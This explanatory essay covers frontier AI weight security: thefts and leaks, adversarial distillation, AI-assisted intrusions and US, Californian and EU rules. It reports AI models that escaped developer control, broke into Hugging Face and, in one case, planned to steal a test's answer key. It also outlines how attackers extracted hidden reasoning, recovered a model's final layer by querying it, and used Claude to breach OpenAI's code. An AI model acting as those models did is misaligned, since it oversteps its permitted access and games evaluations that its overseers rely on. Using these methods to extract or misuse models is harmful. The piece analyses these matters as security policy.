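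Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next frontier model, partly to improve security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research, according to an EconoTimes story linked in the site's *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

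No promise forced Anthropic to do this, which is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But six weeks is very little time for this security work, since even SL4 requires a company to rebuild much of how it works. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The pause in version 2.2 would have lasted until the required security was in place, whereas Amodei's lasts until January, when Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress.

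## Whether weights are what gets stolen: thefts, copying and government action

Amodei delayed a model partly to protect weights from theft, but as of December 2026 no leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its frontier model weights. Less closely guarded weights have leaked. In October 2022, about six months after DasSarma could not think of a case, intruders took the image-generating models of NovelAI, a small company, and the files spread online. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. In early 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

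### What the silence shows

The lack of reported thefts is better evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model than that states haven't. A criminal would probably sell the model, publish it or demand a ransom, which would make the theft known. A state could run the model in secret for years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and that one such theft in ten becomes public. Hearing nothing then lowers the estimate only to about 47%. If nine in ten became public, it would fall to about 9%. RAND's experts had found that most such attacks stay secret, so the one-in-ten assumption is more realistic.

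Victims also have little reason to disclose thefts publicly. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. The public broadcaster KQED made a similar point about AI models that escaped their developers' control in 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such failures, but no law in force requires developers to disclose them publicly, so other developers may have had them too.

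### What thieves and intruders have reached

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved know-how. In May 2022, weeks after 80,000 Hours recorded its interview with DasSarma, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding began moving confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding had secretly taken up roles with Chinese technology companies, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. DasSarma had warned about insiders like Ding, but she worried less about the theft of technical files like these, or of the material taken from Nvidia, than about the theft of model weights.

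In spring 2026 outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations, apparently because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at an Anthropic contractor got in by using their job's access and ordinary online detective work. This is less serious than theft of the weights, because a developer can cut off someone who is using a model on its servers.

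The break-in at OpenAI that CBS News covered went further into the company. Three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Claude to get from OpenAI's user forum into an employee's account, and from there to the company's internal code. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to compartmentalise. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

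*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI and earned a $6,500 reward. They say they stopped once they had proved they had access. Their spending was well within the $10,000 that RAND allows an OC2 attacker, though RAND imagined one professional and Hacktron had three. The episode shows that a small team could reach secrets that might help a rival build a frontier model, but stealing the model itself might take more than $3,000, because a company may defend its weights better than its code.

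### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls adversarial distillation.

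The most useful material is the reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI hides this from customers and shows them a summary. In September 2026 it announced that it had disrupted a campaign, active since early July, to extract the hidden text. The operators manipulated the model's interactions until it reproduced its reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

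OpenAI has also tested how much hidden reasoning helps distillation. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of an OpenAI post, the company trained some copies of the same base model on full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

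US officials had taken up the issue by then. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese actors of copying American models to release apparent equivalents at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. The most detailed charges came in September, when the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) issued a joint warning about the China-based firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these firms had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of exchanges, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

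The agencies described a supply chain built to avoid detection. The firms bought access through resellers and a grey market of proxies, which hid where requests came from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They rejected DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for a training run because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

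Some details of the warning are unreliable. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but neither came out until later that year. Their list for Moonshot includes a small model whose weights OpenAI had published. These look like mistakes in dating and sorting, and they don't refute the general charge, which fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. But they make the warning a less reliable source for exactly what each firm took, or how much of its success came from copying.

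The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元. OpenAI aims to leave copiers with less material, higher costs and slower progress. DasSarma gave a similar reason for defending weights that a state could eventually steal.

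### What the weights still add

If rivals can copy a model from its answers, guarding the weights may not be worth the cost of SL4. Free alternatives strengthen this objection, because a thief who can download a nearly as capable model has less reason to risk stealing one. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes open models from China as cheaper than the leading American ones and "almost as good". DasSarma had accepted a similar point in 2022, that there was little incentive to steal models that outsiders could reproduce.

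The usual reply is that stolen weights give the thief the whole model at once and let the thief remove its safeguards. Distillation also loses the safeguards, which weakens the second point. 新智元 reports OpenAI's warning that copiers get a model's abilities without its protections, and Kratsios made a similar complaint.

Stealing the whole model gives a bigger advantage than copying it from its answers. A copier needs a capable model to start from, chips to train it and the right questions, and the result may be poor at anything the questions didn't cover. Researchers have extracted actual weights by querying a model, but only a few. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large table to score each possible next word. Because every set of scores comes from that same table, enough of them reveal its size and contents. TweakTown's *Researchers break into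 OpenAI's and Google's AI models revealing hidden secrets* reports that a team recovered the whole table from two early OpenAI models for under $20. Edouard Harris of the AI firm Gladstone AI contrasted this with having the weights, when "you just have the full model".

Stealing the weights also defeats every measure that companies take against distillation. A thief can read the model's full reasoning and ask unlimited questions without losing an account, so stolen weights are the best possible source for training further models. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, a rival must steal the weights or the know-how behind them.

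A thief gains more when the alternatives are further behind and AI is moving faster. On the figures in Anthropic's policy, a six-month lead over open-weight models would be equivalent to a threefold increase in computing power at the normal pace of progress, and a ninefold increase at double that pace. If the US agencies are right that distillation is central to the Chinese companies' progress, stopping it would leave their models further behind and make the American weights more worth stealing. The objection therefore applies well to a widely sold model with a close open-weight equivalent, but poorly to the strongest models that companies hold back.

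### AI on both sides of the attack

DasSarma thought that machine learning would probably improve security, after some growing pains. Hacktron's work is an example of those pains. On 23 June 2026 its researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack that worked on their own test system but failed against OpenAI's forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly got past the protection that had stopped them, as Deutscher describes. The developers of the affected code had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, so it was not a zero-day, but the company that made the forum software had not adopted the fix.

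Criminals and spies have made similar gains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which lone attackers ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its hacking tools, then rebuild the tools until they were no longer detected. Detection used to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools, and Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back to defenders. This weakens RAND's ranking of attackers by budget and staff, since a small group can now do some of what used to take a large one. But Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

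Defenders have gained too. PYMNTS's *Faster AI Hacks Spark OpenAI-Anthropic Rift* reports that an OpenAI security tool contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities.

So far attackers have benefited sooner, because they can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a fix protects a company only after the company installs it. Even the formal verification that DasSarma hoped for covers only the properties someone thought to specify, so it might have missed the misconfigured login system that let Hacktron move from the forum to an employee's account. DasSarma's forecast could still prove right in the long run, but by late 2026 AI companies had mostly seen the early problems.

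The same evidence also supports guarding weights. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it credits their safeguards for limiting harmful hacking. It could also ban the attackers who misused its weaker models. Neither protection would work against someone running a stolen copy.

DasSarma's warning that containing a model is a security problem has also held up. In 2026 OpenAI said its own AI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. WNYC reports that one of them had planned to steal the answer key to a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to fight off the intrusion, so publishing weights can help defenders as well as attackers.

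### What governments have required

Neuberger wanted someone to make AI companies do more, but governments have mostly asked them to explain what they are doing. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. They intended the promise to last until regulation covered the same issues, but it set no security standard and no penalty for breaking it.

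Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them. It did not set a minimum level of protection. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A week before that, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that treated weights as a controlled export. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, with exceptions for open-weight models and for firms based in the United States and close allies. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

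The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, and for new standards for high-security data centres serving the military and intelligence agencies. It also encouraged open-weight models. It placed no duty on developers. Congress came closer to requiring security that December, when it passed a defence act that required the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys. That framework can apply only to companies that want military contracts.

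California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. A company can lower its standard, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This gives voluntary policies like Anthropic's some legal force while they last and makes them harder to change quietly. But the law sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its weights to a foreign government without having to report it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

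The European Union comes nearest to requiring a specific level of security. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and they can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. A draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final version lets each company define its own security goal. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, who are essentially the attackers that SL3 should stop, but it need not cover states. Anthropic signed the code, although its own policy leaves out insiders who can reach the systems that process weights, so regulators could reasonably ask how it meets both. Signatories must report serious breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, but the reports need not be public.
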